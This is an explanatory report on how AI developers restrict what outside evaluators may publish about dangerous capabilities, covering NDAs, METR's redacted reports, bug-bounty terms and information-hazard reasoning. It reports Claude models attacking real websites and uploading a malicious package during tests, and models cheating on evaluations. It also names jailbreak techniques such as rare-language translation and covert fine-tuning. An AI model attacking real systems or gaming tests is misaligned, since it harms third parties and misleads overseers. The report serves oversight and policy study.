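# Restrictions on publishing outside researchers' findings about dangerously capable AI models

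## What do outside researchers find, and who can stop them publishing it?

Developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, test them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Outside evaluators, who are not employees of the developer, also test the models. They include nonprofits, university labs, government institutes and consultancies on contract. Much of what they learn appears in public reports, but some is withheld because a company or government objects and has the power to block publication, or because the evaluator decides not to publish it.

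In the autumn of 2026, two leading American developers began to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, has started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and publishes reports on their risks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in November. Staff from four outside organisations will work with the company as "embedded assessors", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators with more access can find more, but they also learn far more that the company regards as confidential.

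### Who does the testing

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the frontier developers' own industry body, concedes that few outside organisations can assess models rigorously and securely. The same testers therefore appear on different companies' lists. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a nonprofit's collection of companies' answers about their safety work, includes OpenAI's list of testers for o3, a model it released in 2025: the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research (which looks for scheming by AI models) and the security firm Pattern Labs. Anthropic's list adds SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consultancy Accenture.

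The British institute is AISI, the AI Security Institute. The American one became CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has apparently changed its name again, since PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) calls it CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center is an independent division of the Commerce Department, though its officials were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House.

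All of these bodies test by invitation, usually before release. OpenAI gave its o3 testers early checkpoints (snapshots of a model still in development) as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company invites outsiders to guard against blind spots and to back up its own safety claims. Invited testers may also get a version with little safety training, which shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. In return for access, the Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to keep to confidentiality agreements and to prove that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. It also advises developers to share only the minimum necessary.

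Other researchers wait until a model is public and test it as any customer could. For example, for the *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), researchers at the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University in Canada held adversarial conversations of several turns with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, and checked the results against the categories of harm in a Canadian bill. These testers don't have to show the developer a draft, but they do need an account, and every account comes with terms of service. They don't need an account if anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models because a person running the model on their own machine has no account to lose.

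### What they find

Capability scores are the most familiar kind of result. An evaluator might report how many "capture the flag" exercises a model solves. In these exercises, the player breaks into a computer system set up for the purpose. The score alone reveals little, and it can mislead because the exercises may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks. But for an unreleased model, even the score is secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved may know what an unreleased model can do, when it is being tested or which developer built it, and they refer to the model by a codename.

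Every score depends on a method of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that an evaluator uses to find out the most a model can do. OpenAI calls the setup around a model its "harness", and explains that the harness can change how well a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. The same model can therefore look weak in one test and strong in another, and a reader who knows nothing about the harness cannot tell what a score means. The first problem with publication is that a full account of the method, which readers need to interpret the score, also tells them how to elicit the ability when it is a dangerous one.

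A third sort of finding concerns flaws in safeguards. The best known is the jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Longpre and colleagues list examples that independent researchers had found in public models by early 2024. One was to translate a forbidden request into a language that is rare in training data. Another was to remove a model's safeguards by retraining it through the developer's own customer interface, using methods the developer could not detect.

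Records of misbehaviour show what a model did rather than what it could do. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on cybersecurity tests in which Claude models reached the open internet and attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. One outside partner had built all of these tests, but Anthropic held the transcripts and searched them, so an outsider who wanted to check the account would have to ask Anthropic for the records.

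The last category, facts about a company's practices, depends even more on the company's cooperation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, and also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR reached that judgement using a private version of the risk report and a large body of other non-public data. Outsiders with ordinary accounts can produce scores and jailbreaks, but they could not have obtained this information by prompting the models.

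### Why someone might want it withheld

The reason for restricting publication that most persuades the public is that a finding could help someone do harm. Writers on the subject call this an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information. The obvious example is a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model.

An unfixed flaw is a weaker, or at least a temporary, reason to restrict publication. Publishing a jailbreak that still works lets anyone use it before the developer can respond, but most of that objection no longer applies once the developer has fixed the flaw. Longpre and colleagues drafted a template policy under which researchers keep a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, after reporting it.

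Keeping trade secrets, by contrast, protects the developer. Anthropic considers computing resources and training details, for example, commercially sensitive. Such material can make up a large part of an evaluation. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other AI developers move faster.

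The remaining motives are embarrassment and the fear of lawsuits. A company is unlikely to give either as its reason for a redaction, so the evidence for them is mostly inference. Longpre and colleagues draw that inference from social media, where platforms that kept researchers out also avoided bad press and litigation. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, more bluntly attributes companies' reluctance to a fear of exposing flaws in their products. The researchers making this claim had met these obstacles in their own work, so they are well informed but also a party to the dispute.

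In practice, the reasons for withholding information get confused even when everyone involved tries to label them honestly. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redactions. Four were labeled "intellectual property protection", but one of those contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. The fifth was labeled "public safety reasons", and METR thought "public safety and operational security reasons" would be more accurate. Both corrections are small, and METR accepted that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though it qualified this for some of the information in one passage. Since the labels were inaccurate even in a friendly case with five short passages, they will be less accurate in a hostile one.

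Overlap also arises because one passage can be sensitive in several ways at once, which better labelling cannot change. A hypothetical paragraph describing the harness that raised a model's hacking score would give attackers a recipe and point to a gap in the safeguards that the developer has yet to close. It might also reveal internal tools that a competitor would like to copy, and it would bring the company bad publicity. A company that wanted to cut the paragraph to avoid the publicity could truthfully cite any of the other grounds. Anthropic's objection to helping rival developers is similarly ambiguous. It plainly serves a commercial interest, but anyone who believes that faster AI development is itself dangerous will also see a safety argument in it, and an evaluator of AI risk may well believe that.

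The right remedy depends on the real reason for withholding a finding. If the finding describes a flaw, it needs a deadline for publication. If it contains a trade secret, a paraphrase that keeps the conclusion and drops the technical detail might be enough. A recipe for a weapon may have to stay private permanently. The public has no reason to accept a cut made only to avoid embarrassment.

### The means of restriction

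Developers restrict what invited evaluators publish mainly by contract. A confidentiality agreement can forbid evaluators to disclose what they see. It may also give the developer the right to read a report before publication and to ask for, or require, changes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although Anthropic cut nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

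Contracts can also limit what an evaluator learns, long before any question of redaction arises. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, said that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts it, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a procedure for getting the company's statement on things they learn informally. Still, the condition might discourage employees from telling an assessor things that are awkward for the company.

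Researchers who test public models sign no such agreement, but they must follow the terms of service, the rules users accept when they open an account. A developer can enforce these terms by closing the account or going to court.

Both groups also risk losing future access, even if no contract clause says so. An evaluator whose work depends on seeing the next model early has reason to keep the developer content. It is hard to establish how often this changes what people publish. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an applicant get into its access programmes, and they describe colleagues who chose milder topics or shared results only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations, and they acknowledge that the sample is skewed. It leaves out researchers whom the risk had already deterred, so it could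 understate the effect as easily as exaggerate it.

Governments, unlike companies, can classify information. Anyone they have cleared to see it then commits an offence by disclosing it, which gives governments control over results, particularly those from their own institutes.

Courts can order a person not to publish, typically when a company alleges breach of contract or misuse of a trade secret, and can award damages after publication. In the United States, a developer might bring a civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, or under the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids bypassing technical locks. Longpre and colleagues document account closures in research on AI models, but the legal threats to researchers they cite come mostly from older computer security research.

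### Seven companies' policies in 2024, and since

A March 2024 paper led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, with co-leads at Princeton and Stanford, remains the standard account of how terms of service affect this research. The team compared the rules of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked whether each company offered researchers special access, paid rewards for reported flaws and gave any legal protection to people who tested in good faith, as well as how it enforced its rules and whether users could appeal.

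Much of the published research on jailbreaks violated the terms of the products it examined. Enforcement was often lax but unpredictable. To the team's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. One artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

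Some companies did offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith researchers, but these promises mostly covered traditional security problems such as break-ins to user accounts. Meta and Anthropic also kept the final say on who had acted in good faith. OpenAI widened its promise to include research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper. But when Stanford HAI summed up the study in February 2025, it still found that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection, even though more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for it.

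The rules have since changed unevenly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) shows Anthropic paying up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with a wide range of forbidden requests. Google's scheme accepted several kinds of attack on its models but excluded jailbreaks, and Meta's covered only privacy and security. These payments reward researchers for telling the company, but do not determine whether they may then tell anyone else.

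The most recent comparison of terms of service is *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026), which uses terms collected from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. It includes only three of the original seven companies, so it cannot show whether the whole group has improved. It found that the terms still varied widely in strictness and specificity, and that they posed particular difficulties for security researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published two months after those terms were collected, still called for protection against both lawsuits and account suspensions. It noted that developers could promise most of this protection in their own contracts without waiting for legislation.

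## What do contracts with AI companies let the company cut?

Developers ask outside evaluators to sign a confidentiality agreement, or nondisclosure agreement (NDA), before showing them an unreleased model or internal company records. Some of these agreements give the company little more than a chance to correct mistakes in the evaluator's report, while others let it block the report's publication. The parties seldom publish the contracts, so most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from notes METR attaches to its reports, company announcements, and people who described the negotiations to reporters.

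### The clauses

The definition of confidential information matters most, because the company's other rights often apply only to information that meets it. A broad definition covers everything the public does not already know. Anthropic had a similarly broad right to redact "any non-public information" from the two reports that METR published on November 5, 2026, as METR explains at the top of the first. Under such a clause, the company does not have to show that publishing a fact would hurt anyone. A narrow definition lists categories, such as customer data or the design of a model, and lets the evaluator publish the rest.

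The evaluator's own results are harder to classify. If METR measures how well an unreleased model breaks into computers, METR produces the score itself, but it can do so only because the company gave it access to the model. If the contract covers anything "derived from" that access, the findings become the company's confidential information, and the company can restrict them like any other secret.

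A right to comment is the mildest form of pre-publication review. The evaluator sends the company a draft, and the company can point out errors or ask for changes but has no formal power over the text. Evaluators have good reason to want these comments, since they can misread a system they have worked with for only a few weeks.

A right to remove facts lets the company have specific confidential material deleted, but not change the judgement based on it. METR used this arrangement for its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, for which four companies approved the non-public evidence that METR could disclose "but had no editorial control". Fact and judgement are easy to separate when the fact is a customer's name, but much harder to separate when the fact is the main reason for the judgement, because an evaluator who has to delete it can still state the conclusion but can no longer argue for it.

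A right to approve the whole text goes further. The evaluator cannot publish until the company consents, and the company does not have to identify a secret or defend a particular cut. The company may never need to refuse, because an evaluator who knows that a paragraph will annoy its reviewers can soften it before they see it. That change would not appear in any record of redactions.

A separate clause determines whether the evaluator may tell readers about the cuts. For the November reports, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. Without such a right, readers cannot tell whether a report is missing something important. Even with this right, METR found some of Anthropic's redactions difficult to describe without revealing the removed material.

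A contract can limit how long the company may review a draft and how long information must stay secret. If the evaluator needs approval and the contract sets no deadline for a reply, the company can block a report by never replying. Even a short delay matters when the report is about a new model, because people decide whether to use or regulate it around the time of its release. After launch, a developer has little reason to hide a model's existence, but it may want to keep its training methods secret for years. A contract that does not distinguish between the two will keep the model's existence secret for as long as the training methods.

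The outcome of a disagreement depends on which of these rights the company holds. If the company may only comment, the evaluator decides what to publish, but if the company must approve the text, it can block publication by not responding. If the company may remove listed categories of information, the two sides can disagree about whether a passage belongs to one. Unless the contract appoints someone else to decide, the evaluator must then either give way or publish and risk a claim for breach.

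Apart from using the review clauses, the company can also end the evaluator's access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it at its own discretion. Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced its current terms with METR, and mainly criticizes METR's social ties to people in the industry, but the point about revocation applies to any voluntary arrangement.

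### METR's reports on OpenAI's models

The best documented case of full approval involves OpenAI. In a "note on independence" in its GPT-5 evaluation, published on August 7, 2025, METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval of this post" because the company had shared sensitive information. METR has used a standard wording for such notes in later reports.

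The legal team's role makes sense because lawyers would check whether METR had disclosed something the NDA covered. But a communications team protects a company's reputation, which an NDA ordinarily does not. The clause gave approval rights to the department with the most interest in how the report would read, though METR has not accused that team of cutting anything for the sake of appearances.

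After publication, Lucas Sato answered for METR in a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong and listed three things that METR had redacted:

- further details of an "assurance checklist", and some of its specific language
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning traces
- some additional context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1

The checklist was a set of questions that METR put to OpenAI. METR explains in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. Evaluators need that kind of assurance because a test can understate a model's abilities for reasons that do not show in the score. The exact wording of the questions and answers has some value to outsiders, because a reader who has only a summary cannot tell whether METR received firm answers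 to precise questions or vague answers to loose ones, which would be less reassuring.

A model's reasoning traces, or chain of thought, are the text it writes while working towards an answer. METR used an AI system to read GPT-5's traces. This turned up many cases of cheating on the tests and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Another researcher who doubted that conclusion would want to read long, unedited extracts, some of which OpenAI's review removed. The interim report seems less important. Its date shows that OpenAI had seen at least some of METR's results six days before the public did, but the missing context could be ordinary.

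METR defends the arrangement by saying that none of the redactions affected its conclusions, a point Sato repeated in the same discussion. METR also disclosed it prominently and listed the cuts when people asked. It called the GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward in assessing catastrophic loss of control, and credited this partly to the checklist and the reasoning traces. METR could therefore argue that refusing the approval clause would have been worse, because an evaluator who refused might have had much less to publish, even with complete freedom to publish it.

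METR's assurance is a reasonable defence of this particular report, but it covers only the changes made during review. It cannot show how the prospect of review affected the first draft, which METR itself might not know.

OpenAI kept the requirement for later models. In November 2025 METR attached the same note to its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming. METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to the two dangers it had considered, which were AI automating AI research and development, and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside anyone's control. METR estimated that the model would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 162 minutes (its "50% time horizon"), with an uncertainty range of 75 to 350 minutes.

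The low-risk judgement also relied on the absence of risk-critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives. METR could hardly have established this from test scores alone and would have needed OpenAI to tell it about the training. The report therefore shows why an evaluator might accept strict terms to get that information.

METR concluded in both of these reports that the danger was low, and OpenAI had good reason to let the public read that. Its consent is therefore weak evidence of how its communications team would have used the approval clause on an alarming report.

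By June 2026 OpenAI was sharing more. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, access to the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the tools around the model, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). The note on independence had not changed, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve the post.

METR accepts these terms even though it takes no compensation for this work, according to its page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies have, however, given it access to their models and free use of them. The same page lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. It wrote the other three without company involvement, about models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download.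 METR did not need a company's approval to publish those three, but the developers also gave it no private information about how they had trained the models.

### The gpt-oss review

A smaller review shows more precisely what an approval clause can remove. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone could download and retrain. OpenAI's researchers tried to retrain it to reach the "High" level of danger in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for classifying hazardous capabilities, to find out whether a malicious person could do so. They tried this in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and called the method malicious fine-tuning. METR's job was to criticise these experiments, not to test the model itself.

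OpenAI considerably narrowed the scope of METR's work before METR began writing. Recommendations were in scope only if they concerned better elicitation or additional evaluations, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days with obtainable data. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions about mitigations. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The contract gave METR no occasion to form an opinion on the release, so there was none for OpenAI to cut under a review clause.

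Within those limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA, so the result on that test might decide whether a later model counted as High. METR asked OpenAI to check the test's robustness and to train the model on data that more closely resembled the test. OpenAI did both. It found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and it reran all the models on a corrected version.

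OpenAI reported that it had incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table shows eight. The difference is probably the urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed, which was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it classifies models through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, the company said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, meaning limits it had fixed before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

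METR made only one material cut. Its draft had compared the published paper on malicious fine-tuning with an earlier version to discuss how OpenAI had followed up the request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR complied, disclosed the removal in a footnote, and wrote that its conclusions had not changed.

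A comparison of two drafts about risk thresholds would not help anyone build a weapon, and it is hard to see how it would help a rival train a better model. Whether the passage was harmless or embarrassing to OpenAI, the company did not have to argue that publishing it would cause harm, because it treated the whole class of document as confidential, even after the final paper had appeared. METR could still criticise the missing thresholds, and did so at some length, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had handled the criticism.

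### The pledges of September 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. He also said external evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence".

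Neither phrase rules out redaction. A company could leave every conclusion in an evaluator's words and still remove the documents and figures behind it, which is roughly how the Frontier Risk Report had worked. Amodei's promise also covered only key findings, and most of a report is other material. Outside experts wanted the details settled in advance. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, listed conditions for embedding evaluators in response to the two companies' offers.

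Anthropic had meanwhile chosen Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, though it conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). No standards yet exist for what an embedded evaluator should do. Anthropic controls both Faculty's access and its fee, which is an important difference from METR's position.

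On October 13, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought more control over what evaluators could publish than the pledges implied. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies wanted significant control because they were concerned that the findings might reveal trade secrets. Citing the Reuters story, Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, several weeks after Amodei's essay. One of the two sources said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

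Only two anonymous sources gave this account, and people close to a negotiation may want to influence it. But neither company's reply amounts to a denial. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. Anthropic keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work.

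The reply gives too favorable a picture of Anthropic's arrangements with evaluators it already knew. Anthropic had a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not use it. METR reached its own conclusions in its study of research acceleration, published three weeks after the Reuters story, but Anthropic decided how much of the reasoning readers would see.

The policy for new firms is also strict, because they need the company's approval to publish. A new firm is more likely to misunderstand a model, which is a good reason for the company to comment on drafts but does not explain why it needs to approve them. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, then an evaluator it pays cannot publish without its consent.

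OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts. This is hard to reconcile with METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published less than four months earlier, for which OpenAI required approval of the entire post. The company may have changed its policy between June and October, or it may still hold the right to approve whole reports but mostly use it to remove details.

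Reuters also saw a contract. Stan summarises one provision as allowing evaluation firms to publish confidential details without the company's consent, at the laboratories that already use the contract. If that were right, some developers would have given up the power that Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating to keep, on terms more liberal than any METR has disclosed. A provision that *forbids* publication without consent would fit the rest of the story much better, and the paraphrase could easily have lost a negative. The summary is too doubtful to be evidence that any developer lets evaluators publish confidential details without its consent.

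### The fear of leaks

According to Reuters' sources, the companies worried most that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to competitors. The negotiators discussed having the developer's employees watch the embedded team as it worked, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from the others while they were there.

The companies' worry about leaks is at least partly genuine, since METR tests models for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each would like to know what the other is about to release. Both companies are also seeking valuations of a trillion dollars or more in possible stock market listings, according to Reuters, so a leak would cost them more.

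Evaluators have their own protections against leaks. METR limits who may know about an unreleased model and makes a secret copy of its testing software for each evaluation, so that colleagues on other projects cannot see how the team has adapted the code. Its systems also block people from sharing documents externally unless somebody has explicitly marked them for sharing (METR, 2026). These measures suit evaluators who test a model remotely, but they do less to prevent leaks by someone who has spent three months in a developer's office and remembers what the researchers there were excited about.

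But a right to edit reports does little to stop someone from carrying a secret to a rival, since they would do it in conversation rather than in a public document. Barring a person from working at two companies at once addresses the danger directly without changing the report. Extending that ban to whole organisations would do more harm, because METR could no longer compare developers, as it did when it examined four of them for the Frontier Risk Report. Having company staff observe the evaluator has a different drawback, since employees may speak less freely when a colleague is watching.

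Control over the text does address another worry, that an honest evaluator might unknowingly publish something valuable to competitors. But the secret and the safety finding are often the same information. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that what the laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

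### What Anthropic and METR agreed

On October 15, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

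The publication terms appear in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, which quotes the announcement at length. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, but it cannot veto publication. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they covered.

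These terms are much better than the ones METR accepted from OpenAI. Anthropic can't approve or reject the text as a whole, and each cut has to fit a category that both sides agreed on before anyone knew what the evaluators would find. The most unusual term is METR's right to say publicly that a redaction is unjustified. This gives METR some leverage in a disagreement, because Anthropic must consider how an unreasonable demand would look in print. Anthropic still has the final say over the passage itself. Several people have proposed a neutral referee, but the announcement leaves that choice for later.

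The categories may also be broader in practice than they look. A developer could argue, for example, that much of the evidence about a model's abilities hints at its architecture. The examples do not include training methods or computing resources, although Anthropic regards both as commercially sensitive. Either the full list is longer than the examples, or METR gained more freedom than the rest of the announcement suggests.

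Three weeks later METR published its two November reports, for which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That is broader than the short list of categories in the October terms. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of terms cover different projects. METR dates its latest risk assessment exercise to August through October 2026, so it had probably agreed to the conditions for that exercise before Anthropic wrote the October terms. If so, the first report from the embedded team will be the first test of the October terms. If Anthropic meant those terms to cover the November reports as well, it had already departed from them.

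### Confidentiality in bug bounties

Companies also pay individuals to report flaws through bug bounties, and for the most sensitive subjects they choose the participants themselves. OpenAI ran two such programmes on biological misuse in the summer of 2025, one for its ChatGPT agent and one for GPT-5. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer a full set of questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to apply or be invited, and had to sign an NDA that covered all prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications.

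These terms are stricter than any of METR's. Under METR's contracts, a report is expected to appear, and the company has some power over what it contains. The bounty agreement covers the result too, so a participant who defeats the safeguards may not say so unless OpenAI agrees. OpenAI has a strong reason to keep the winning prompt private, because it might help someone get instructions for a biological weapon. It has a much weaker reason to keep the other things the agreement covers private, such as whether anyone succeeded, how long it took and how the company responded. An attacker would learn little from those facts, and they would help the public judge how well the safeguards work.

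## Does publishing a dangerous finding help people misuse it?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues exceptions to what most people assume, that spreading true information does more good than harm. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous without any details, because a well-prepared person can work them out. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps people do it, as with the nuclear bomb.

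Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", the risk created by drawing attention to information that is already public. An attacker does not know which of many possible methods would work, so a publication that identifies the most promising one saves them a long search. This weakens the common defence that a dangerous fact was already online. An evaluator who reports that a model is unusually good at one step of making a biological weapon may show an attacker which model to use and what to ask it for, even if the report contains no new biology.

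A finding can be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense and still be worth publishing. He set out only to list the harms information can cause, not to weigh them against its benefits. His list even includes embarrassment and the loss of intellectual property to a rival firm, so a developer could apply the term to almost anything it does not want published. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary may conclude that a concealed idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

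### What an attacker would learn

The case for withholding a finding depends on how much it would teach a capable wrongdoer that they could not easily learn elsewhere. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, and whether they could use it. Publication therefore most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. A well-funded state laboratory may already know how to get a model to help with an attack, and a complete beginner may be unable to follow the instructions.

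The form of publication affects who falls into this zone. Ready-made attack code brings in people with very little skill, while a deep scientific insight can help even experts if few of them would have reached it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A state might find any published jailbreak on its own within days, but many more people could not.

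Researchers often argue that somebody else would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this argument aside and ask what policy they would want their whole field to follow. Their approach is persuasive when the other likely publishers are fellow researchers who might accept the same policy, because without one, each could excuse a harmful publication by pointing to the rest. It is less persuasive when the other likely publisher is a hobbyist on a jailbreaking forum who will ignore any policy.

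### From a score to a transcript

An evaluator who has gotten a model to show a dangerous ability can publish the result at roughly four levels of detail: a score, a general description of the method, the exact prompts or training recipe, and the model's outputs.

Of the findings a researcher might publish, a test score helps an attacker least. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied a model whose weights anyone can download, ranks 13 models on a test of practical knowledge about laboratory work with human pathogens. Beam came first with 61%, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert. The ranking might help a wrongdoer choose a model, but only one percentage point separated the top five, so the choice hardly matters. The scores are more useful to defenders, because governments learn that the ability is widespread and companies that make DNA to order learn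 that they cannot count on a dangerous customer being ignorant.

A general description might state that the evaluators retrained the model on biology papers, or let it search the web and check its own work. This helps an attacker who had not thought of the approach, but the attacker would still have to do most of the work. Other evaluators can use the description to judge whether the score is a fair estimate, and other developers can look for the same weakness in their own models. For some jailbreaks, though, a general description is enough to carry out the attack. Anyone who reads that a model answers forbidden questions asked in a rare language can try it within a minute.

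Publishing the exact prompts or training recipe most helps attackers with little skill, who can copy them without understanding them. The developer needs the same details to reproduce and fix the flaw, but the evaluator can send them privately. Withholding the details from publication hurts other researchers more, because they cannot repeat the test.

The outputs can be the most dangerous level of detail to publish. Correct instructions for a weapon stay useful after the developer has fixed the model, and a reader can use them without access to the model. The outputs might also be wrong but sound confident, and only an expert who reads them can tell. More detail is not always more dangerous, since a full transcript of a model cheating on a programming test would be no use to a terrorist.

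### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how the decision to publish can depend on the level of detail. The added harm is the number of people who learn something new, times the increase in each person's chance of a successful attack, times the damage from a successful attack. But publicity may also lead to a faster fix, which avoids harm equal to the number of people who already had the method, times the fall in their chance of success, times the same damage.

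The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluator finds a jailbreak that gets a model to help with cyberattacks, and a successful attack would cause $1 billion in damage. If the evaluator publishes the exact prompts, 500 people learn the jailbreak, and each one's chance of a successful attack rises by 1 in 100,000. The added expected harm is 500 × 0.00001 × $1 billion, or $5 million. Another 100 people already knew the jailbreak. Publicity makes the developer fix it sooner, which lowers each of these people's chance of success by 2 in 100,000 and avoids 100 × 0.00002 × $1 billion, or $2 million, in expected harm. Publishing the prompts therefore increases expected harm by $3 million overall.

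Now suppose the evaluator publishes only the score and a general description. Only 50 people can work out the rest, so the added harm falls to $0.5 million. The developer feels slightly less pressure, but a faster fix still avoids $1.5 million of harm.

| What the evaluator publishes (invented numbers) | Added harm | Harm avoided by a faster fix | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
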